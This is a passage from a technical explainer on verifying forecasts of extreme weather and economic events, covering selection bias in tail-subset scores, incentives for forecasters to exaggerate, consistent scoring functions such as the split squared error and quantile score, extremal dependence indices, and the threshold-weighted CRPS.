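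This lowers tail MSE even more than adding a constant does. In the simulation, switching to this strategy would lower the perfect forecaster's expected tail MSE to about 0.13 and raise its overall MSE to about 4.8.

The same bias affects probabilistic forecasts. Lerch and colleagues repeated the simulation with these forecasts and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score that is lower for better forecasts. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster scored 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, but on the top 5 percent the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. A gradual weight, such as one that rises slowly with the observed temperature, would also make the score improper. The sound alternatives score every case and weight thresholds instead of outcomes.

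### Rankings of US growth and inflation forecasts

Lerch and colleagues also looked for the dilemma in real forecasts. They used two statistical models, each in two versions, to forecast US economic growth and inflation for the 106 quarters from the start of 1985 to the middle of 2011. The simple model predicts each series from its own recent values. The joint model predicts growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. The standard version of each model has fixed coefficients and constant uncertainty, and the flexible version lets both change over time.

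They then restricted the evaluation to about 10 percent of the quarters, those with growth below 0.1 percent or inflation above 0.98 percent. These are the CRPS values for forecasts of the current quarter, where lower is better:

| Model | Growth, all quarters | Growth, weakest quarters | Inflation, all quarters | Inflation, highest quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.167 | 0.214 |
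| Simple, flexible | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Joint | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| Joint, flexible | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.162 | 0.302 |

Over all quarters, the flexible simple model was the best for both variables, and it was also the best when forecasting four quarters ahead. On the selected quarters, it lost its lead in every case. For growth four quarters ahead, it came third of the four models, with 0.970 against 0.870 for the standard simple model.

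A likely reason is that the standard models generally had wider prediction intervals. A wide interval gives more probability to a slump, which improves the score in quarters when one occurs. It worsens the score in calm quarters, but the restricted score excludes those.

Strangely, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter when scored on the selected quarters. The simple model's restricted CRPS was 0.157 four quarters ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter. Lerch and colleagues treat this as another result of selecting by outcome.

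Noise could account for part of this, because 10 percent of 106 quarters is only about ten cases, too few for the difference between 0.654 and 0.659 to mean anything. The study's results therefore can't be used to separate noise from selection bias, though the simulation shows that selection alone can reverse a ranking. When Lerch and colleagues used a sound weighted score on all the quarters, the rankings were again similar to the overall ones.

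In related work on human forecasters, *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. It supports this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and the experts who had succeeded with a bold prediction were the worst forecasters over the long term. Someone who often predicts extremes will get some right, and an evaluator who looks only at those will not see the other predictions.

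### How forecasters can game the selection

An evaluator might try to avoid the problem by selecting cases differently. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, works through four options for a weather agency with two systems that forecast hourly rainfall. One is fully automated and cheap. The other costs more, and its operators see the automated forecast before issuing their own. The agency asks each system for the mean of its forecast distribution and scores it by squared error.

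Over two years the systems perform about equally well, and most of the rain falls between 0 and 10 mm an hour. The operators of the expensive system say that it is better in heavy rain. The agency gives them 12 months to show this on heavy-rain hours, with a limit of 20 mm, and will shut the system down if they fail. Each way of choosing the hours gives the operators a different best strategy:

| Hours that the agency scores | Best strategy for the expensive system |
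|---|---|
| The observation is at least 20 mm | Forecast the average of the outcomes above 20 mm, however unlikely they are |
| Either forecast is at least 20 mm | Forecast 20 mm whenever this should beat the automated forecast, otherwise be honest |
| Either forecast or the observation is at least 20 mm | Forecast 20 mm whenever this should beat the automated forecast, otherwise 19.9 mm |
| The automated forecast is at least 20 mm | Be honest |

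The strategies in the second and third rows are for hours when the automated forecast and the operators' honest forecast are both below 20 mm. If either is 20 mm or more, the hour counts anyway, and the operators do best by submitting their honest forecast.

If the agency scores the hours when either forecast reaches 20 mm, the operators can fill the test with hours they expect to win. Suppose the automated forecast is 4 mm and the operators believe the mean is 14 mm. An honest forecast of 14 mm leaves the hour out of the test, but a forecast of 20 mm brings it in. The 20 mm forecast is 6 mm from the operators' mean and the automated forecast is 10 mm from it, so they expect to win by 64 mm² (100 − 36). If they believed the mean was 6 mm, a forecast of 20 mm would probably lose, so they would forecast 6 mm and the hour would not count.

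Adding the observed extremes to the selection makes the problem worse. In the case with a mean of 6 mm, the hour now counts if at least 20 mm of rain falls, so the operators forecast 19.9 mm. If less than 20 mm falls, the forecast isn't scored. Otherwise, 19.9 mm is much closer to the observed amount than 6 mm would be.

If the hours are selected by the automated forecast alone, the operators of the expensive system can't influence which hours count, so their best strategy is to forecast honestly. But the developers of the automated system can avoid the test completely by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Taggart's solution is to keep all the hours and use a scoring function that emphasises heavy rain but is still consistent for the mean, which means that an honest forecast of the mean gets the best expected score.

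These strategies can arise without anyone cheating. If a developer tries ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest tail RMSE, that version will probably exaggerate. Automatically tuning a model to minimise tail RMSE would have the same effect.

### Selecting by the forecast to check calibration

Selecting by the forecast is still useful for checking whether one forecaster is well calibrated. An evaluator can select records by forecast, taking all the days with a forecast of about 35 °C to see what happened, or by outcome, taking all the days that reached 35 °C to see what the forecasts had been.

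If the forecasts are calibrated means, the observations on days with a forecast of 35 °C should average 35 °C, apart from noise. Likewise, the average observation should match the average forecast in any group of days chosen using the forecast alone, such as the 50 days with the highest forecasts. The forecast was made before the outcome occurred, so choosing days by forecast does not favour those that turned out hotter than predicted.

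Sorting by the observation has no such answer, because the average of an ideal forecaster's forecasts on days that reached 35 °C depends on how predictable the weather was. Lerch and colleagues therefore recommend against sorting this way. In their simulation, the highest 5 percent of the perfect forecasts have an average error of zero, while the highest 5 percent of the extremist's forecasts are 2.5 too high on average, which makes the exaggeration obvious.

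This check can assess one forecaster but can't rank two. If the evaluator selects days by one model's forecasts and scores another model on them, the second model can look biased even if it is calibrated. In the simulation, the unconditional forecaster is calibrated but has no information about individual days, so its constant forecast of 0 is too low on average when the perfect forecast is high.

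Ensemble forecasts need the same care. A common check is the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls in each position when sorted together with the ensemble members. If the ensemble is reliable, every position is equally likely and the histogram is flat. Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017), in *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, showed that choosing days by the observation makes the histogram clearly uneven even for calibrated ensembles. They recommend choosing days by the forecast instead, but warn that this can also produce false patterns.

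One such pattern comes from the limited size of the ensemble. When an evaluator selects days with a high ensemble mean, some are selected only because the members came out high by chance. That chance does not raise the observation too, so the observation tends to rank low among the members. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, credit this finding to an earlier paper, *Rank histograms of stratified Monte Carlo ensembles*, and suggest two remedies. The evaluator can group the days by something else known when the forecast was made, such as earlier observations or a separate high-resolution forecast, or by the mean of the members and the observation together, which treats the observation like any member.

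### When the bias is small

The bias depends on how much of the variation is unpredictable. If forecasts were always exactly right, selecting by the outcome would cause no bias, because each forecast would equal its observation. Lerch and colleagues found that when they made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster ranked first on the tail subset as well.

The table below extends their setting, with the ideal forecaster and the top 5 percent of observations. The shortfall is in standard deviations of the observations. The last column shows how much the tail RMSE would fall if the forecaster added the best possible constant to every forecast.

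| Share of variance that is noise | Average shortfall | Possible cut in tail RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 67 percent | 1.38 | 64 percent |
| 33 percent | 0.69 | 42 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.21 | 17 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.10 | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.02 | 2 percent |

An exaggeration as crude as the extremist's improves the score only if noise makes up more than about 61 percent of the variance. Smaller exaggerations improve it at any level of noise, as long as the forecaster adds less than twice the average shortfall. So the bias is a serious problem for forecasts of the economy or of weather ten days ahead, and a much smaller one for forecasts of tomorrow's temperature.

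For the town in the worked example, assume that daily maxima over the whole year are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and that an ideal forecaster has an RMSE of 1.8 °C. The variance of the forecast errors is then 5 percent of the variance of the daily maxima. On the hottest 5 percent of days, the ideal forecaster's predictions would be 0.8 °C too low on average and have an RMSE of 1.95 °C.

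If this forecaster added 0.8 °C to only the highest tenth of its forecasts, the tail RMSE would fall to about 1.8 °C and the overall RMSE would rise from 1.80 to 1.82 °C. Two models can therefore have nearly the same overall RMSE but different tail RMSEs just because one of them has a warm bias in its highest forecasts.

The bias also depends on the threshold. A separate threshold for each month removes the seasonal cycle, which is the easy part of the forecast. If temperatures vary around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the same forecaster would be about 1.7 °C too low on the top 5 percent, twice as much as with a single threshold for the year.

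### Checking models A and B

Model A has a lower RMSE than model B on the 50 hottest days (2.0 °C against 2.3 °C). An evaluator can use the existing data to check whether selection bias explains the difference.

The mean error on the 50 hottest days shows how much of each model's tail RMSE comes from forecasting too low on average. Suppose it is −0.2 °C for A and −1.2 °C for B. The MSE is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors around it, so the standard deviation of the errors is √(4.0 − 0.04) = 1.99 °C for A and √(5.29 − 1.44) = 1.96 °C for B. These are almost identical, so A's lower RMSE comes entirely from its higher forecasts on those days.

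That could still be a sign of skill, because a forecaster with better information has a smaller shortfall. To check, the evaluator can compute each model's mean error on the 50 days when its own forecasts were highest. If A's forecasts are 0.9 °C too warm on its 50 days and B's are 0.1 °C too warm on its 50, A exaggerates in hot weather. With 50 independent days and errors of this size, the standard error of a mean error is about 0.3 °C, so 0.9 °C is probably not chance, though this is less certain if some of the days belong to the same heatwave. If A's mean error were also close to zero, its lead on the hottest days would be more convincing.

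Errors on the hottest days are still useful as a description of what happened, and Van Velthoven and colleagues report errors on observed extremes alongside sound scores. A hospital planner may well want to know that the forecast was typically a degree too low on the hottest 5 percent of days, which helps in deciding how much spare capacity to keep. But the planner cannot use this to correct tomorrow's forecast, because nobody knows yet whether tomorrow will be one of those days.

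## Scoring point forecasts of extremes

A point forecast is one number, and several numbers can honestly summarise the same belief. Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow an 80 percent chance of staying dry and a 20 percent chance of a thunderstorm with 30 mm of rain. The mean rainfall is 6 mm, the median is 0 mm and the 95 percent quantile is 30 mm. A single run of a weather model would show either 0 or 30 mm. Before choosing a score, the evaluator needs to know which of these the forecaster meant to provide.

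### Matching the score to the forecast

The best forecast depends on the error measure. On the thunderstorm day, a forecast of 6 mm has the lowest expected squared error, 144 mm² compared with 180 mm² for a forecast of 0. But a forecast of 0 has the lowest expected absolute error, 6 mm compared with 9.6 mm for a forecast of 6 mm.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how badly a mismatch can distort a ranking. The simulation had 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A statistician knew the true mean for each day and forecast it. Two other forecasters had no information and gave the same number every day. Relative error here is the absolute error divided by the forecast, and lower is better in every column:

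| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician, forecasting the mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, adapting to the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The statistician loses narrowly to one constant forecast on the MAE and to the other on relative error. In the last row, the statistician has the same information but gives the best forecast for each measure (the median for the MAE and 2.37 times the mean for relative error), and has the lowest score in every column.

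A scoring function S(x, y) gives the penalty for forecasting x when y occurs. It is consistent for a summary T, such as the mean, if reporting T gives the lowest expected penalty whatever distribution F the forecaster believes in:

E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every x, where Y follows F

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Gneiting recommends that evaluators either announce the scoring function in advance, so that forecasters can adapt to it, or ask for a particular summary and use a scoring function that is consistent for it. Some summaries, such as the conditional value-at-risk (the mean of the worst few percent of outcomes), have no consistent scoring function, so an evaluator cannot rank forecasts of "the average of the worst 5 percent of days" this way.

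A single model run is one draw from a distribution, not a summary of it, so neither option suits it. Suppose the run and the observation are independent draws from the same distribution with variance σ². The run's expected squared error is then 2σ², while that of the distribution's mean is σ². The run's RMSE is therefore 41 percent higher, even though the model is perfect.

On record-breaking days, however, a single run can have a lower RMSE than the ensemble mean. Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's single run, HRES, forecast higher temperatures than ECMWF's ensemble mean for more than 80 percent of heat records in 2022, and that its RMSE on the records was much lower. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the mean. That is probably not the whole explanation, because an ideal ensemble member would be above the mean only about half the time, even on record days. HRES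 may also have benefited from its finer resolution and from reference data that came from its own starting conditions. The RMSE on records mixes these effects with the difference in target, so it cannot show which system forecasts better.

### Splitting the squared error at a threshold

Lerch and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no obvious way to adapt the evaluation of point forecasts to emphasise extremes, but Taggart later found a sound method for forecasts that are meant to be means. It splits the squared error at a threshold a into a part for values below a and a part for values above it. The two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, and the evaluator computes both on all cases.

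For a forecast x and an observation y, the upper part is:

S₂(x, y) = (y − a)² [y ≥ a] − (x − a)² [x ≥ a] − 2(y − x)(x − a) [x ≥ a]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 if it is false. Here are four days with a threshold of 35 °C:

| Day | Forecast | Observed | Upper part | Lower part | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 36 | 38 | 9 − 1 − 4 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
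| Miss | 34 | 37 | 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 | 5 | 9 |
| False alarm | 37 | 34 | 0 − 4 + 12 = 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Quiet day | 20 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If the forecast and the observation are both above the threshold, the whole squared error goes into the upper part. If they are on opposite sides, the squared error is split between the upper and lower parts. The quiet day has a large error, but its upper part is zero, and the error does not matter to someone who acts only above 35 °C. A tail-subset RMSE would leave out the false alarm, which has the largest upper part of the four.

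The upper part is consistent for the mean because of its form. Let φ(t) be (t − a)² above the threshold and 0 below it. Then:

S₂(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

This score is the height of the curve φ at the observation minus the height, at the same point, of the tangent drawn at the forecast. Because φ is convex, it never lies below its tangent, so the score is never negative. According to Gneiting, under weak conditions the scoring functions that are consistent for the mean are exactly those of this form, with φ any convex curve. Squared error uses φ(t) = t².

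The formula also gives the penalty for an exaggerated forecast. If the forecaster's true mean is μ, forecasting x instead raises the expected upper part by S₂(x, μ). In the earlier example, tomorrow's maximum had a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the threshold was 34 °C. On days above 34 °C, an honest forecast of 33 °C has an expected MSE of 6.3, while a forecast of 35.3 °C has an expected MSE of 1.1. If we instead average the upper part over all days, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.84 and the exaggerated one 5.1.

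Forecasters also no longer have an incentive to shift every day's forecast upward by a constant. When the honest forecast is above the threshold, adding 0.8 °C raises the expected upper part by 0.64 °C².

### A test with 10,000 cases

Taggart tested the split on two artificial forecasting systems. The observations followed a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 15. System B's errors always had a standard deviation of 2. System A's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.4 when the observation was well below 10 and about 3.6 when it was well above 10. Taggart drew 10,000 independent cases and split the squared error at 10:

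| Mean score | System A | System B | 95 percent interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 | −0.12 to 0.36 |
| Lower part | 0.61 | 2.65 | −2.16 to −1.92 |
| Upper part | 3.53 | 1.36 | 1.97 to 2.36 |

The interval for the difference in overall scores includes zero, so the overall scores do not show which system is better. Splitting the score at the threshold clearly shows that A is better below it and B is better above it. Taggart suggests using A when both forecasts are below 10 and B when both are above it. If the forecasts are on opposite sides of 10, one option is to average them.

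The test was easy because the systems differed by a lot in the upper region and there were many cases there, around 3,400, since about 34 percent of the observations were above 10. It shows that the split can reveal a difference that is missing from the overall score, but it does not show that the split can do so with 50 extreme days.

A second example in Taggart's paper used real forecasts of daily rainfall in Sydney from two Australian Bureau of Meteorology systems, covering July 2018 to June 2020. The weight rose steadily from 0 at 35.8 mm to 1 at 42.2 mm instead of jumping at a single threshold. Sydney exceeds the lower amount on about 12 days a year and the higher on about 6. Under this weighting, one system was better at forecasting the mean and the 90 percent quantile one and two days ahead, but worse at forecasting the 25 percent quantile one day ahead. The better system in heavy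 rain therefore depended on which summary was forecast. However, two years would normally contain only about 24 days above even the lower limit.

### What the upper part measures

Taggart also interprets the score in terms of an investment decision, using a result from *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015). Suppose an investor can pay θ today for an asset that will be worth y tomorrow, and buys it if the forecast x is above θ. If the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of θ, a perfect forecast would have led to the same decision, so there is no regret. If they are on opposite sides, the investor either loses θ − y or misses a profit of y − θ.

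The squared error is twice the sum of this regret over all possible prices. The upper part is calculated the same way, but only over prices of at least a. This is why the false alarm in the table scored 8 and the miss 4, although both errors were 3 °C. The thresholds between 35 and 37 °C are 1 to 3 °C from the false alarm's outcome of 34 °C, but only 0 to 2 °C from the miss's outcome of 37 °C.

A Murphy diagram plots the average regret at each threshold. In Taggart's test, it shows that users with thresholds above about 8 should prefer B and the rest should prefer A. The diagram is more useful than a single score because each user can look up their own threshold.

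The Python package scores includes the split, and its documentation has an example with 1,000 artificial rainfall totals between 0 and 50 mm. One forecast is about 10 percent too low and the other about 10 percent too high. Their overall MSEs are 5.40 and 5.38. The part of the MSE above 40 mm is 2.24 for the low forecast and 3.21 for the high one. Their errors mirror each other, so a tail-subset RMSE would be about the same for both. The high forecast does worse above 40 mm largely because it predicts more than 50 mm on the wettest days, while rainfall in these data never exceeds 50 mm.

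The regret interpretation fits only users whose gains and losses grow with the distance from their threshold. A hospital needs a quantile instead if it pays a fixed amount to open a cooling centre and suffers a fixed loss if the centre stays closed on a hot day. If the loss is ten times the cost, the hospital should open the centre whenever the chance of passing its threshold is above 10 percent, which is the same as whenever the 90 percent quantile is above the threshold.

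### Limits of the split

The upper part still favours forecasts of the mean. Biegert and colleagues report that Olivetti and Messori also used Taggart's weighted squared error to compare AI models with HRES. Biegert and colleagues object that the mean minimises this score too, so it arguably favours AI models that learned to forecast the mean. The score removes selection bias but does not correct for models forecasting different targets. One response is to convert each point forecast into a probability distribution before scoring it.

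A high threshold causes a different problem. When the outcome is hard to predict, forecasts of the mean rarely reach extreme values, so most of them get the same upper score. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the expected upper part above 1.64 is 3.3 for the extremist, who always exaggerates, and 0.016 for the perfect forecaster, so the score clearly separates these two. But the unconditional forecaster, who always forecasts the long-run average, scores within 1 percent of the perfect forecaster. The perfect forecaster's means are above 1.64 only about twice in 1,000 cases, so nearly all of that forecaster's information about extremes goes unused.

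The upper part is consistent for the mean but not strictly consistent, because all forecasts below the threshold get the same score on a given day. Taggart points out that a small positive weight below the threshold restores strict consistency. In practice, the weight on ordinary cases has to be large enough to affect the score noticeably, which makes the score less specific to extremes. Lowering the threshold involves the same trade-off. For tomorrow's temperature, which is much easier to predict, forecasts of the mean reach high thresholds often enough for the split to work well.

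### Forecasts of a high quantile

Someone who cares about extremes can ask for a high quantile directly. The quantile score, also called the pinball loss, is consistent for the quantile at level α:

- if y is at least x, the score is α(y − x)
- if y is below x, the score is (1 − α)(x − y)

For the 90 percent quantile, the score is 0.9 for each degree the observation is above the forecast and 0.1 for each degree it is below. A forecast of 36 °C scores 1.8 on a day that reaches 38 °C and 0.2 on a day that reaches 34 °C.

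Suppose ten similar days have maxima of 30, 31, 32, 32, 33, 33, 34, 34, 35 and 36 °C, and a forecaster gives the same forecast for all of them:

| Forecast | Average quantile score (90 percent) | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 33 °C | 0.70 | 1.4 °C |
| 35 °C | 0.30 | 2.2 °C |
| 36 °C | 0.30 | 3.0 °C |
| 38 °C | 0.50 | 5.0 °C |

Any forecast from 35 to 36 °C is a valid 90 percent quantile of these ten values, so all of them get the best quantile score. A forecast of 38 °C scores worse, so exaggerating does not help. The MAE is lowest at the median, 33 °C, so a forecaster who provides the quantile that the user requested would get a worse MAE. The documentation for *scores* describes this conflict for a wind forecaster who has to predict the 90th percentile but is judged by MAE.

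The quantile score can also be split at a threshold. To compute the part above it, the evaluator raises every forecast and observation below the threshold to the threshold and then computes the usual score. With a threshold of 35 °C, a forecast of 36 °C on a day that reaches 31 °C scores 0.1 instead of 0.5.

This shortcut does not work for squared error. In the example with a mean of 33 °C and a threshold of 34 °C, raising values below the threshold to 34 °C before squaring the differences would make 34.4 °C the best forecast.

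The score for a high quantile uses every day, but its average still depends on a few large exceedances. In 1,000 days, only about ten observations should exceed a well-calibrated 99 percent quantile, and the score weights these most heavily.

### Counting exceedances

Many users only want to know whether the forecast warned of an event. The evaluator can turn each forecast into a yes or no by checking whether it exceeds the threshold, do the same for the observation, and count the four combinations. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give an artificial example with 1,000 cases and 100 events:

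| | Event happened | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Event forecast | 55 hits | 45 false alarms |
| No event forecast | 45 misses | 855 correct rejections |

The common measures are:

- recall, or the hit rate: the share of events that were forecast, 55 / 100 = 0.55
- precision: the share of warnings that were followed by an event, 55 / 100 = 0.55
- false-alarm rate: the share of non-events with a warning, 45 / 900 = 0.05
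- frequency bias: the number of warnings divided by the number of events, 100 / 100 = 1
- F1: twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus the misses and false alarms, 110 / 200 = 0.55

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, is 91 percent here, but never forecasting the event would give 90 percent. If the event occurs in 1 percent of cases, never forecasting it gives 99 percent accuracy, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out.

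Recall, like tail-subset RMSE, ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicts the event gets perfect recall. Precision alone rewards a forecaster who warns only when almost certain. A report therefore needs both, and the frequency bias shows whether the forecaster warns too often or too rarely.

Frequency bias and recall also depend on whether the forecast is a mean or a single run. In the example with a mean of 33 °C and a threshold of 34 °C, a forecast of the mean never exceeds the threshold, so both scores are zero. A single ideal run exceeds it as often as the observations do.

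This probably explains part of what Zhang and colleagues found for record-breaking weather. The AI models forecast too few records and had low recall, while HRES forecast roughly the right number. Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold at which a forecast counted as a warning and plotted precision against recall. At the same recall, HRES had better precision for heat, cold and wind at every lead time. Smoothing alone cannot easily account for this, because lowering the threshold makes up for forecasts that are uniformly too muted.

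However, each system was scored against its own reference data, and precision depends on how many events those data contain. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 28 percent more heat records in the data normally used to judge HRES than in ERA5. If the same was true of the years in Zhang and colleagues' study, it would have raised HRES's precision on heat records.

### Why the measures collapse for rare events

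Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, distinguishes two problems with verification measures. The measures are noisy when there are few events, and most also drift towards a trivial value as events become rarer, which a larger sample does not prevent.

There are two reasons for the drift. The first is that false alarms come from the large number of days without an event. Suppose the hit rate stays at 0.55 and the false-alarm rate at 0.05 while the event becomes rarer:

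| Share of cases with an event | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 10 percent | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 percent | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The forecaster distinguishes events from non-events equally well in every row, so a difference in F1 between a year with many heatwaves and a year with few could come from the weather rather than from skill. Two models tested on the same period face the same events, so this effect does not bias the comparison between them.

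The second reason is that a higher threshold makes the forecasting task harder. Ferro and Stephenson illustrate this with 6,266 six-hour rainfall totals at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, from 1998 to 2003, and forecasts from an old Met Office model. As they raised the threshold, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell towards zero, so the forecasts look useless for extremes when judged by hit rate. They look perfect when judged by the odds ratio (hits times correct rejections, divided by misses times false alarms), which rose towards infinity.

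The drift also affects decisions when the forecaster gives a probability and the evaluator looks for the best threshold for issuing a warning. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) showed that as events become rarer, the threshold that maximises F1, accuracy or the Matthews correlation (the correlation between the yes/no forecasts and outcomes) moves towards 0, where the forecaster always warns, or 1, where the forecaster never warns.

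Nikolopoulos proposes dividing the hit rate by a weighted average of the false-alarm rate and 1, with the weight reflecting an institution's aversion to false alarms. The best warning level then stays between the extremes, and in an application to loan defaults it was between 4 and 9 percent. The argument assumes that the loss from a missed event grows roughly in inverse proportion to the event's probability, which may be true of bank failures. The hospital's cost and loss are fixed, so its right warning level is 10 percent however rare the hot days are.

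### Extremal dependence indices

Ferro and Stephenson address this by measuring how quickly the share of cases that are hits falls as the event becomes rarer. If the event occurs in a share p of cases and the forecaster issues warnings at random equally often, the share of hits is p². With skilful forecasts, it falls more slowly. For many kinds of data, it shrinks roughly like p to the power 2/(1 + λ), where λ is 0 for random forecasts and larger for better ones, up to 1.

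The Eskdalemuir forecasts had a λ of about two-thirds. By this formula, making the event ten times rarer would cut their hit rate by about 37 percent, compared with 90 percent for random forecasts.

An earlier index, the extreme dependency score, estimated λ from the hit rate and the share of cases with an event. It ignored false alarms, so always forecasting the event gave a perfect score of 1. Ferro and Stephenson replaced the share of events with the false-alarm rate, F. With H as the hit rate, the extremal dependence index is:

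EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

The symmetric version gives the same value if the evaluator swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[F × H × (1 − F) × (1 − H)]

The EDI and SEDI both range from −1 to 1, with 0 for random forecasts. In the example with 55 hits, the EDI is 0.67 and the SEDI is 0.71. Both would be the same in every row of the table above because they depend only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. As the threshold rises, they also converge to a meaningful value instead of approaching 0 or infinity.

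The evaluator should first choose the warning level so that the number of warnings equals the number of events, for example by comparing the top 5 percent of forecasts with the top 5 percent of observations. Otherwise, the score's limit as events become rarer can depend on how the frequency bias changes with the threshold. Matching the two numbers removes the bias from the score, so Ferro and Stephenson suggest reporting the bias separately. At Eskdalemuir, the model forecast rain about 20 percent too often at low thresholds and about 10 percent too rarely above 4 mm.

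With this adjustment, the index measures how well the forecasts could separate events from non-events after correction. This is a reasonable way to compare a smooth forecast with a single run, but it doesn't measure how well a user would do by acting on the raw forecasts. A flood warden who uses the raw forecasts also needs to know the bias.

According to ECMWF, SEDI has been used to verify rainfall forecasts from the Met Office and ECMWF. *PARDIG* (2026) estimates rainfall from satellite observations and reports SEDI with the frequency bias for thresholds up to 25 mm an hour.

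Papers do not all use the name "SEDI" for the same formula. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) uses it for a hit rate, the share of observed highs and lows that the forecast also placed in the correct tail. A forecaster could improve this score by exaggerating every departure from the average. SEDI values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

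SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero, which is likely when there are only a few events. Both indices are harder to game than the earlier score, but Ferro and Stephenson have only numerical evidence that randomly cancelling warnings cannot improve the SEDI of a forecaster who is better than chance.

The noise does not go away either. After the adjustment, and with m independent events, the standard error is:

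SE(EDI) ≈ 2 |ln F + H ln H / (1 − H)| / [H (ln F + ln H)²] × √(H(1 − H) / m)

In the example with 100 events, the standard error is 0.05, so an approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.56 to 0.77. With the same rates but only ten events, the interval would run from 0.34 to 1.00.

Counting exceedances also ignores their size. If the forecast is 34.9 °C and the threshold is 35 °C, a day that reaches 35.1 °C and a day that reaches 42 °C both count as misses. The upper part of the squared error is 0.01 for the first day and 49 for the second.

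## Scoring probabilistic forecasts of extremes

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of exceeding any threshold, so an evaluator can score those chances and give more weight to the thresholds that matter most. The score is still averaged over every day, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in.

### One threshold: the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that tomorrow's maximum will pass 35 °C. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

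BS = (p − o)²

Lower is better. This forecast scores 0.04 if the day stays below 35 °C and 0.64 if it passes. If the forecaster's true belief is q, the expected score for reporting p is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The Brier score is proper because the term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q.

Brier scores for rare events are close to zero even when the forecasts cannot tell one day from another. If an event happens on 1 percent of days, always forecasting a probability of zero scores 0.0100, and always forecasting 1 percent scores 0.0099. A skill score is easier to interpret.

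### All thresholds: the CRPS

Like a count of exceedances, the Brier score ignores how far the observation passes the threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by adding up the Brier scores at every threshold. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} equal 1 if the observation y is at most z and 0 otherwise:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

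The score has the same units as the forecast. It can also be written with two independent random draws, X and X′, from the forecast distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the observation. On its own, it would reward forecasters for putting all their probability on the median. The second term removes that incentive by giving credit for spread. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error.

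Most days are ordinary, so the average CRPS mainly reflects ordinary conditions. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from short-range rain forecasting, where models predict the strength of radar echoes in dBZ. A dry pixel can have a value as low as −32.5, and rain starts at about 10. Differences between values far below 10 dominate the CRPS, even though all of those values mean no rain.

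### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Gneiting and Ranjan emphasised the extremes by putting a weight on the thresholds:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) cannot be negative, and the evaluator must choose it without looking at the outcomes. The most common choice is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, so the integral starts at t.

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with a forecast that follows a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, in a place where the record is 40 °C. The table gives the Brier score in the middle of each one-degree step above the record, for a day that reaches 43 °C and for a day that reaches only 38 °C:

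| Threshold | Forecast chance of passing it | Brier score if 43 °C occurs | Brier score if 38 °C occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5 °C | 69 percent | 0.095 | 0.478 |
| 41.5 °C | 31 percent | 0.478 | 0.095 |
| 42.5 °C | 7 percent | 0.871 | 0.004 |
| 43.5 °C | 0.6 percent | 0.000 | 0.000 |

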